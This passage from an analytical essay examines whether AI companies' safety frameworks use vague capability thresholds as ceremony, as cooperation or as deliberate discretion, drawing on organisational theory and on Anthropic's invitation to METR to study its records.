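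Internal documents would reveal more. If a company's staff use an exact cut-off while the published framework says only "significantly", someone chose to keep the public version vague. If the staff have nothing more exact, the company may be honestly uncertain, or the framework may not be guiding their work. Earlier drafts could show whether a lawyer removed a number or there never was one. California's lawsuit may make some of this material public.

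It would also help to know what a company does when a model reaches a threshold and nobody outside has noticed. If the framework is ceremonial, the work will continue as before. If it is cooperative or deliberately vague, it may affect the work, but only a cooperative company would let others help decide what the threshold means.

Meyer and Rowan predict that organisations will try to minimise inspection. Anthropic instead invited METR to study its records, but kept control of the terms. That looks more like a company guarding its discretion than one hiding an empty procedure.

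Two of these explanations can easily be true of the same sentence. A broad capability threshold may suit every company's tests and also protect the company that wrote it. Eisenberg's theory includes both effects. Vagueness and ceremony also go together, because a policy is easier to separate from the work when nobody can measure its goal.

Cooperation and ceremony are harder to combine, because a passage that several groups need for their work can't be purely ceremonial. They can still occur in different parts of one document, as when customers use the benchmark results in a system card to choose a model but nobody at the company consults the section on governance. A useful passage can also become ceremonial over time, as happened on a small scale when teams copied old data cards.
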